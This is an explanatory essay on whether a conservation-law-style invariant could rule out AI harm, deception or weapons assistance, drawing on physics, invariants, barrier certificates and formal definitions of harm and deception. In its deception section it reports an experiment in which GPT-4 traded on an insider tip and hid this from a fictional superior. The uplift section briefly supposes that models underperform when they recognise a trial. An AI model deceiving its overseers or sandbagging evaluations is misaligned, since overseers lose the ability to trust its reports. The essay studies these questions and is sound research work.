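# Can a conservation law forbid dangerous AI behavior?

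## How a conservation law rules something out

A conservation law states that the total of some quantity in a physical system stays the same whatever happens inside the system. Energy, momentum and electric charge all obey such laws. These laws are often used to rule things out. For example, conservation of energy lets an engineer reject a design for a perpetual motion machine, a device that would keep delivering work without fuel, before examining any of its parts.

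People understandably want something similar for AI. A large neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and software agents, consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to foresee everything the network will do. Testing covers only the situations the testers thought of. A law that ruled out harm, deception or help with weapons would cover the rest too. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have made this comparison with perpetual motion when arguing for AI systems with proven limits. Whether such a law could exist depends on what the physical argument requires.

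*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) compares two explanations of why a supposed perpetual motion machine fails: it would violate a conservation law, and a certain axle exerts too little torque on a certain wheel. Both are true, but an inventor who knew only about the axle might waste a lot of time modifying the machine. Correcting a chatbot's bad answers one at a time is rather like modifying the axle.

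A *conserved quantity* is a number determined by a system's state that no permitted process changes. A *monotone* is a number that permitted processes can change in only one direction. For example, the entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never decreases. A *budget* is a fixed amount of a resource. Every action uses part of it, and the total used cannot exceed it. An *invariant* is any feature of a system, numerical or not, that every permitted step leaves unchanged. The color of the square under a chess bishop is a non-numerical invariant.

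### Energy and the lifted kilogram

Energy suits this kind of argument because every state of a system has an energy, the energies of the parts add up to the energy of the whole, and no process changes the total energy of an isolated system. Nave points out in *Conservation Laws* that no known system is strictly isolated.

*Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, illustrates the bookkeeping with a child who owns 28 indestructible blocks, which his mother counts every evening. One evening she finds only 26, then notices an open window and two blocks outside. Another evening the child forbids her to open his toy box, so she weighs it, subtracts the 16 ounces of the empty box and divides by the three ounces that each block weighs. Each block hidden under dirty bathwater raises the water level by a quarter of an inch, so she can count those too. The total is always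 28. She can count the blocks in the box without looking inside, which makes the method attractive for opaque machines, but she needs a formula for every place a block could be.

A one-kilogram weight near the Earth's surface weighs about 9.8 newtons, so lifting it by 10 meters takes at least 9.8 × 10 = 98 joules. When it comes down, it returns at most 98 joules. A cycle of lifting and lowering therefore can't yield surplus energy, however many times it runs and whatever pulleys, magnets or springs the inventor adds. Real machines also lose energy. If the winch and the generator are each 80 percent efficient, the lift consumes 122.5 joules and the descent returns 78.4.

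The 98-joule minimum applies to every possible machine, including those nobody has built. The Feynman Lectures on Physics gives an argument for this that doesn't depend on how a machine works. Suppose machine A raises a three-pound weight to a height X by lowering a one-pound weight one foot, and runs equally well backwards. Suppose machine B does the same job but raises the three pounds to a greater height Y. After B runs, the three-pound weight can do some work as it sinks from Y to X. Running A backwards then lowers it the rest of the way and returns the one-pound weight to its starting point. Both weights are back where they began, yet they have done work without any energy being supplied. If perpetual motion is impossible, then no machine can lift the weight higher than a reversible one does. A similar argument shows that X is exactly a third of a foot. The book cautions that this reasoning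 rests on a hypothesis that might have been false and that took experiments to support.

Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines only because energy also has a lower bound. Deutsch asks what would follow if a system's energy could fall forever. That system could supply energy to its neighbors without end while the total stayed constant, so it would be a perpetual motion machine that obeyed the conservation law. The conserved total and the lower bound together form a budget.

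### The argument in general form

Nothing in the logic is special to physics. Let I(s) be the value of some feature in state s, and let the system start in state s₀. Suppose that

- every state has a value of I;
- whenever a permitted step leads from s to t, I(t) = I(s);
- no harmful state h has I(h) = I(s₀).

Then the system can never reach a harmful state. The value starts at I(s₀) and each step preserves it, so every reachable state has the value I(s₀), which no harmful state has. The last condition in the list, called *separation*, is the hardest to meet for AI.

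Computer scientists know this as the invariant principle. MIT's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter, credits it to Robert Floyd in 1967 and says he was excited by how widely it applied. In one of the chapter's examples, a player has two jugs and may only fill them completely, empty them completely or pour one into the other. With jugs of 3 and 9 gallons, the amount in each jug is always a multiple of 3, so the player can never measure out 4 gallons. Replacing the 9-gallon jug with a 5-gallon one makes 4 gallons reachable, because the guarantee depends on exactly which steps are permitted.

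A monotone gives an inequality instead of an equality. If permitted steps can never raise a number M, then no state with a higher M than the start can be reached. *State machines*, a set of lecture notes by Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), compares an invariant to total energy and a monotone to mechanical energy, which friction can reduce and nothing in a closed system can restore.

In the budget version, each action has a cost of zero or more, and the total cost cannot exceed B. The *minimum cost of a harm* is the lowest total cost of any sequence of actions that brings it about. If B is below that minimum, the harm cannot happen. Similarly, a machine with 90 joules of energy cannot lift the kilogram to 10 meters, no matter how cleverly its designer arranges the parts.

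The minimum is hard to establish because it has to hold for every method, including undiscovered ones. The Feynman argument gives such a minimum for lifting weights. For most tasks, people know only how much the best method found so far requires, which can be far more than the minimum. For example, raising a number to the 1,000th power the obvious way takes 999 multiplications, but repeated squaring takes at most 22, according to the bound that MIT gives. Someone who knew only the obvious way might think that 100 multiplications were too few.

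### The mutilated chessboard

A conservation law can forbid an outcome that looks little like the conserved quantity, as a puzzle published by the philosopher Max Black in 1946 shows. Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighboring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed.

Dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that has two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so the difference between the numbers of uncovered squares of the two colors stays at 2 however many dominoes are placed. On a fully covered board the difference would be 0, so this rules out every arrangement without a search.

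The proof needs a number that stays fixed as dominoes are placed and has a different value in the outcome to be excluded. The outcome itself does not have to be a conserved quantity. "Fully covered" is not one, and neither is the number of covered squares, which goes up by two with each domino. The same applies to AI, so the objection that harm is not conserved does not show that a conservation law can't forbid it. The law would only need a conserved quantity whose value in harmful outcomes differs from its value in every state the system can reach.

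Separation is sufficient to rule a state out, but not necessary. A state may share the starting value and still be unreachable for a reason that the chosen quantity does not capture. For example, suppose a full board loses the two neighbors of one corner square and two squares of the corner's own color from elsewhere. Thirty squares of each color remain, but the board cannot be tiled because no domino can cover the corner.

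There is also no recipe for finding the right quantity. Abel and colleagues call the choice "a bit of an art" and show why with the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three tray. The aim is to put the tiles in order, starting with only 7 and 8 swapped. A natural quantity to count is the number of pairs out of order. It goes from 1 to 3 to 5 in the first few moves, but it always changes by an even number, so the invariant is that it stays odd. The solved position has zero pairs out of order, which is even, so it is unreachable. John McCarthy proposed the chessboard problem in 1964 as a hard test for automated proof. One standard method of mechanical reasoning needs exponentially many steps on his formulation, while a person who thinks of the colors can give the proof in three sentences.

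### Programs, machines and impossible tasks

Programmers use the same logic to show that a loop, a block of instructions that a program repeats, gives the right answer. To compute a to the power b, the repeated-squaring program starts with x = a, y = 1 and z = b. On each pass, it multiplies y by x if z is odd, then squares x and halves z, dropping any remainder. For 3 to the power 5, the values of (x, y, z) are (3, 1, 5), (9, 3, 2), (81, 3, 1) and (6561, 243, 0). In every triple, y times x to the power z is 243. The program stops when z is 0, when that quantity equals y, so y must be the answer. This argument shows that the program is correct for infinitely many inputs without testing each one.

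Engineers have a counterpart for machines that move continuously, such as vehicles under automatic control. It is a *certificate*, a checkable argument that a system can never reach a given set of states. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie look for a function B of the machine's state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never rises during any motion the machine can make. Such a B is a monotone, and the machine stays safe because reaching an unsafe state would require B to rise. The method doesn't require calculating the machine's path, and it allows for disturbances of unknown size within stated limits.

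Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a looser version, which requires only that B not be rising when it equals zero. Taken literally, this version admits some unsafe machines. For example, a point could move along a line at constant speed from x = −1 to a forbidden state at x = 1. B = x³ would still meet all the conditions, because its rate of change is zero when the point crosses x = 0. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) uses a strict condition, that B must be falling wherever it equals zero, which rules out this counterexample.

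Barrier certificates remain a standard tool. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that the step-by-step systems it treats are safe if and only if such a certificate exists. Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledge that constructing a certificate is generally not easy and that even checking a proposed one is hard, although both are tractable when the equations are polynomial. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) notes that the set of states a certificate encloses contains every reachable state and usually others, so some harmless states may end up on the wrong side of the barrier.

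Constructor theory, which Deutsch proposed in 2012, goes furthest in treating impossibility as basic. Physics usually predicts what will happen from a starting state and laws of motion. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) instead starts from the principle that all other laws are statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and keep its ability to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a heat engine. A *task* is a list of allowed inputs, each with its allowed outputs. A task is impossible if the laws of nature limit how accurately any constructor could perform it. Under a conservation law, every task that would change the total of the conserved quantity in the things it acts on is impossible. Deutsch adds that two tasks that are impossible separately can be possible together if they would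 break the law by equal and opposite amounts. This matters to anyone writing rules for separate AI components.

Constructor theory is still young. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) reviews experiments on its principles. Physicists test these principles as they would test the conservation of energy, either by testing more specific theories that comply with a principle or by showing that a task it forbids can be done. The results so far concern physics, and the theory has no theorem that one could simply apply to neural networks. It does give an unusually clear account of what a law of impossibility has to specify.

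### Two ways the argument could fail for AI

Deutsch allows a task to mention only the intrinsic attributes of things, never their names or locations. Turning a structure with the Eiffel Tower's specification into a billion toy models, plus waste, is a task, but turning the Eiffel Tower itself into them is not, because being that particular tower isn't part of the iron's physical state. Harm may have the same problem. If the harmfulness of an AI system's output depends on who receives it and what they intend, then the system's states don't determine whether the output is harmful, and no function of those states can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

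The other possibility is that the quantity exists and every step preserves it, but harmful and useful states share the same value. Neural networks already provide an example, since their training has conservation laws. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derived such laws for Transformers, the design behind most language models, and *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended them to further components. Some common layers have no conserved quantities except trivial constants. In others, certain differences between the sizes of weights stay fixed in idealized training and drift slightly in practice.

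Tran and colleagues explain the idea with a toy network that has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and multiplies its input by their product. Idealized training never changes a² − b². If a starts at 2 and b at 1, the network doubles its input. Training it on examples where the right answer is minus twice the input takes it to a = 2 and b = −1. Its behavior has reversed, but a² − b² stayed at 3 throughout. Because the researchers define these laws to hold for every possible set of training data, the laws cannot distinguish a network that learned something dangerous from one that learned something useful.

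## What harm, deception and weapons assistance are defined by

Researchers have proposed exact definitions of harm, deception and help with weapons, and each depends on more than the AI system's present state. A conservation law for AI would be easiest to find if all three depended only on that state. The energy of a lifted weight, for example, doesn't depend on how the weight got there or on what would have happened if someone had left it on the ground.

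### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent survive, but everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, while some of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this example in *Counterfactual harm* to show that survival rates don't measure this difference.

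Their definition starts from the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To make this exact, they use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of random background factors. One can rerun such a model with the same background factors and a different action, which shows how the same patient would have fared. For an action a, circumstances x and an outcome y, the harm compared with a default action ā is

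h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum is over every outcome y* that the default action could have had. P is the probability, given what did happen, that the default action would have led to y*. U, the utility, measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum with zero excludes cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default action. Those cases count towards benefit, which has a mirror-image formula.

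Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who died from treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, which makes the expected harm 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1's expected harm is 0. The expected benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, the same as the rise in survival from 50 to 80 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility. An algorithm that maximizes expected utility therefore ranks the two treatments equally.

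Their main theorem covers *factual* objectives, which score actions, circumstances and outcomes but not what would have happened otherwise. Standard machine learning algorithms use these objectives. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. According to the theorem, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a policy that maximizes the objective take strictly harmful actions. Retraining the algorithm under the new conditions does not prevent this.

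The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the person cares enough about outcomes that, among the default action and two others, the best outcome of any one is better than the worst outcome of any other. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because it shows that a damaging change exists but not how likely one is. It also counts an objective as harmful if even one of the policies tied for best under it is harmful. When the objective is the person's own expected utility, it can count as harmful only when there is a tie, because a less harmful action can't have a higher expected utility than the action that maximizes it. Breaking the tie correctly would still require the causal model.

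Other objectives can fail even without a tie. In an example from Richens and colleagues about doses of the drug aripiprazole, an objective that penalizes variable results selects lower, less harmful doses in the original data. They then imagine that untreated patients' results vary much more and that higher doses reduce the variation. The same objective now selects doses that are worse on average and more harmful. A causal model allows harm to be weighed directly against benefit. In the original data, a slightly lower dose cuts expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the treatment's effect.

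### How the baseline changes the verdict

The harm formula takes a default action as an input, and changing the default can change the calculated harm. If a patient dies after a bystander does nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. If a doctor does nothing when guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6. The harm is then 0.6, even though the patient's body and the course of the disease are the same in both cases.

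Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

*Strict harm* also requires that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. To decide whether an event "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, one imagines the alternative event while holding some other facts fixed. This handles the case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison implies that it did him no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him, and with that fact held fixed, he would have lived without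 the heart attack.

The default utility depends on custom and entitlement. Beckers and colleagues hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities can be identical in both cases. They consider this flexibility an advantage, because people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default.

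Their main example is a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, and the manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. This outcome has a utility of 0.5, a collision 0 and no injury 1, and the default is no injury. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved to safety. If he is right and the model includes warning him as an option, the car strictly harmed him, even though its software and the accident are the same. The formula of Richens and colleagues is just as sensitive to how the case is modeled. It gives a harm of 0 if the default is doing nothing and 0.5 if the default is warning Bob.

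Each group has counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug itself, so the default should be no drug. Their own counterexample is an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier will die either way, because one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer stays on the bank and another will if the officer swims out. But the definition of Beckers and colleagues lets one hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, so it counts the officer's staying put as harm.

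Even a full causal model with agreed utilities and an agreed default may not settle whether an action harmed someone. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, which happens to stop a second thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, but people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by counting all the consequences of the shot but leaving out the theft's effect on the second thief. The equations don't determine which consequences to count, so someone has to choose.

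### Measuring harm from data

Survival rates alone do not determine how much harm a treatment does. If 80 percent of patients in a trial survive with a treatment and 50 percent survive without it, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, because no patient is observed both with and without the treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) therefore assumes a correlation between each patient's two possible outcomes. Suppose a new treatment is better by one unit on average, and outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit under either treatment. Their formula implies that the new treatment harms about 24 percent of patients if the correlation is 0, and about 1 percent if it is 0.9. The correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

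The method then penalizes harm relative to a reference action. In an illustration with four patients and two rounds of treatment, choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms half the patients on average. Switching to medication in the second round lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate.

Pairwise comparisons of harm can also go around in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical case with three options for latent tuberculosis:

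- With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep the latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- With weak antibiotics, one in six recovers without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. If each option had a single harm score and these comparisons followed the scores, they could not form a circle. The circle depends on changing the baseline between comparisons and ignoring how much each patient gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which are equal for all three options on their scale. That avoids the circle, but this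 kind of measure cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

An AI system's expectations about harm are similarly hard to establish. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the setting where people observe it. From its behavior there, observers can infer a range for how much harm it believes it does, but not always a single value. For example, an AI might prescribe a drug because it expects 80 percent of patients to survive. It would do so whether it expected the drug to work like treatment 1 or treatment 2, so an observer could not tell from the prescription whether it expected the drug to kill anyone.

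Unlike energy, harm therefore cannot be calculated from the present state of an AI system alone. The definitions also refer to the affected person's interests, the surrounding causes and a baseline that somebody has to choose. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

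### Deception and the beliefs of two parties

The traditional definition of deception is causing someone to believe what is false. As *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes, critics find this too broad because it includes honest mistakes. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in 2023, by which an agent deceives when it intentionally causes a false belief that it does not itself hold. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it formally. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

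- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here by behavior, so the definition can apply to a machine whether or not it has a mind. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Roughly, this means the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

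Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a simple war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent holds back, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness and gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent holds back and the signaller gets 2, so the best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak.

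A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had observed strength and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. It defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent were certain to hold back.

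This counts as deception even if the opponent is not naive. The opponent can know that signallers always defend and correctly estimate a 90 percent chance that a signaller is strong. Holding back is then a sensible bet, but the definition treats acting on that bet as believing that this signaller is strong.

The game is a bluff. A poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand and gets an opponent to fold has deceived that opponent in the same sense. The definition doesn't depend on whether the rules allow the bluff or whether anyone minds, so a law against this kind of deception would forbid some skilled poker play.

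A sincere error is not deception, because the speaker believes what it says, but a misleading true statement can be. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in a crash. The seller knows that the previous owner crashed it, but answers, "I've driven it for two years without a scratch." If the buyer concludes that the car has never crashed and buys it, as the seller intended, the seller has deceived the buyer with a true sentence. The same answer would not deceive a buyer who already knew about the crash from the repair records.

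Role-play is harder to classify. A user who asks a chatbot to play a spy isn't deceived when it gives a false name, since the user doesn't believe the name is real. But a prompt can also include a fictional character for the model to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4, playing an investment manager in a simulated market, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from a fictional superior. Shkolnikov argues that the experiment doesn't show that the model formed its own aim to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role and the objective.

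Ward's conditions apply regardless of where an intention came from, but they require that someone holds a false belief. Nobody had to hold one in the simulation, because the superior was fictional and the experimenters knew the truth. If a company used the same model with the same prompt to report to a real superior, the same words could meet all three conditions.

Other definitions have weaker requirements. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. An attempt can fail, so this definition doesn't require the listener to believe anything. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, doesn't require intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favor. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue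 From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* likewise measures deception by what the listener ends up believing, and this measure matched human judgments better than four earlier ones.

The definition by attempt is the most promising of these for finding deception in the system's own state, since it refers only to the speaker's beliefs and intentions. But beliefs and intentions are hard to find in a language model. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks for the number. Shkolnikov points out that if the chatbot always selects the highest-scoring next word until the final question, every run of the game reaches the same state. If it then picks the answer partly at random, one run may produce 7 and another 3, so the earlier state can't have held a different secret number in each run. The answer "7" is then neither a truthful report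 of an earlier choice nor a lie about one.

Shkolnikov also describes a machine that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the machine favors misleading anyone, even though this announcement looks like a plan to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that what a language model appears to believe changes easily with context. If an experimenter describes a different situation and the model's answers change, the model may have new beliefs, be playing a role, or be misleading the experimenter on purpose.

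Testing Ward's definition of deception, like measuring harm, requires a comparison. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible setting of a small game. The program needs both players' policies and a reference policy for judging what the agent intends. They also trained an agent with its influence on the other player removed. This prevented deception in both of their games, but in one of them the agent could earn points only by informing the other player, so it learned nothing.

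### Weapons assistance as uplift

How much a piece of information helps someone with weapons depends on what they already know, just as a paragraph on reading circuit diagrams may let a beginner finish a repair but be of no use to an electrician. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with the means they already had. If a person's chance of success is p₀ without the system and p₁ with it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀, or p₁/p₀ as a ratio.

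*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that whether uplift is good or bad depends on who benefits and to what end. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker might learn the same amount from the same biology lesson. Weapons assistance is therefore uplift on a task that leads towards a weapon, for a person who intends to make or use one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Active Site, reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five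 tasks that stood in for skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizable effect, and the LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group also got further through the intermediate steps. Still, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models are now well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much uplift current models provide.

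A model's test scores are a poor guide to uplift. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, a co-author recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Testers can measure such a score without involving a novice, but uplift also depends on whether a novice can ask the right questions, recognize a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand.

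Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with two groups of novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training did coding tasks, typically one each. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company involved in the study, reports that novices with LLMs also outperformed experts. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

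The baseline matters here as much as it does for harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared help from the AI model Beam with help from another model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. Beam's users scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison helps a developer who wants to know how much risk a release adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It does not show how much Beam would help someone who has no AI, and a model could pass such a test merely because its rivals are equally dangerous.

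*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that measured uplift across the full sequence of steps to a weapon has remained low and has sometimes fallen from one model generation to the next. One possible reason is that models underperform when they recognize a trial. All of these trials estimate average uplift across groups, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without help. The volunteers stand in for attackers, so the trials measure knowledge and skill but not the intent that would turn uplift into weapons assistance.

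The table shows what each definition refers to besides the AI system's own actions.

| Definition | Alternative course of events | Belief | Intention | Recipient's prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, according to Richens and colleagues | What the default action would have led to | No | No | No |
| Harm, according to Beckers and colleagues | What a different event would have led to, with some facts held fixed | No | No | No |
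| Deception, as Sahbane and colleagues state it | What each agent would have done in other circumstances | The recipient's false belief, which the deceiver does not share | The deceiver's | Only through the recipient's belief |
| Deception, according to *AI Deception* | What the receiver would have done without the signal | The receiver's false belief | No | Only through the receiver's belief |
| Weapons assistance | How well the person would have done without the AI system | No | The recipient's | Yes, as part of the baseline |

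## Whether the system alone fixes what is harmful

The argument that a guarantee about an AI system alone cannot identify harm has two premises and a conclusion:

- A certificate takes account only of the system: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal states and its outputs.
- Two deployments can agree in all of these even though one does harm and the other doesn't.
- Therefore, no function of the system equals harm.

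The conclusion follows because a function always gives the same value for the same input.

Suppose two firms run the same AI agent, a program that can use tools such as email, with the same instructions and the same files. In both firms, the agent forwards a price list to the same outside accountant. She still works for the first firm, but the second dismissed her last month for leaking documents, and nobody told the agent. The two agents are in the same state and send the same message, but only the second firm is harmed. Later replies may make the agents' states differ, but only after the price list has been sent.

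*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) makes the same point with a forwarded email. It defines harm to an *owner*, the person or organization that deploys an agent, as a fall in the owner's utility that the agent's actions cause. The definition compares the owner's situation before and after the actions, rather than with what would have happened otherwise. The paper's proposition is that every classifier will miss some harm to owners if it sees the content of an action but not what the owner owns, whom the owner trusts or what the owner has authorized.

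Taken literally, the proposition is false, because a classifier that flagged every action would miss no harm. The email supports the slightly weaker claim that a classifier must either miss a harm or block a harmless action, because any verdict on the email is wrong for one of the two firms. Of these two errors, only missing a harm violates a safety guarantee.

### Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about meaning in 1973. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical he called XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a counterpart there. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her counterpart could be alike in every internal respect, yet "water" meant H₂O when she used the word and XYZ when her counterpart did. Putnam concluded that what a word means depends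 partly on the speaker's surroundings.

Unlike Putnam's twins, whose bodies contain different kinds of "water," two copies of an AI model can be exact duplicates. Suppose two copies of a chatbot work for clinics in different towns. Each receives the same question and replies, "The clinic is open today." The sentence refers to a different clinic in each town, so it can be true in one and false in the other. Where it is false, it could seriously harm a patient who travels to the clinic in an emergency.

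Some facts about a speaker may not depend on its surroundings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1980 that psychology should describe mental states by their relations to one another, which the twins share. Similarly, a speaker's sincerity might depend only on its internal state, even if the truth of what it says does not. Research on detecting lies inside AI models relies on this possibility.

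### Young's inequality

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that no specification of harm can be complete. The *entropy* H of something measures how uncertain it is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known outcome has 0. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let O be whether an outcome is truly harmful, and let S be everything that a specification contains. Young's theorem states that

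I(O; S) < H(O).

The proof has two steps. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information the specification lacks. If the two sides were equal, the specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts the first step.

By definition, however, H(O) − I(O; S) equals H(O | S), the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. The strict inequality therefore means only that some uncertainty remains, which the first step of the proof assumes. O can be external without any uncertainty remaining. A coin toss is external to a written record of the toss, yet an accurate record removes all uncertainty, so I(O; S) and H(O) both equal 1 bit. In a later passage, Young writes ≤ instead of <, which is always true but allows for a complete specification.

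The email example shows how the inequality can hold or fail. Suppose half of the firms that run the agent trust the accountant, and sending her the price list is harmful only to the others. Harm has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's state is the same in every firm, so it provides no information about whether sending the list is harmful. Adding each firm's current list of trusted recipients raises the mutual information to 1 bit, which leaves no uncertainty.

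Young does give a reason to expect some uncertainty in practice. "Harm" can mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, and people weigh these differently. Young calls this spread of meanings *semantic entropy*. It is a good reason to doubt that anyone could fully specify harm in general, but it is a much weaker objection to a narrow rule, such as a ban on emailing addresses not on a list.

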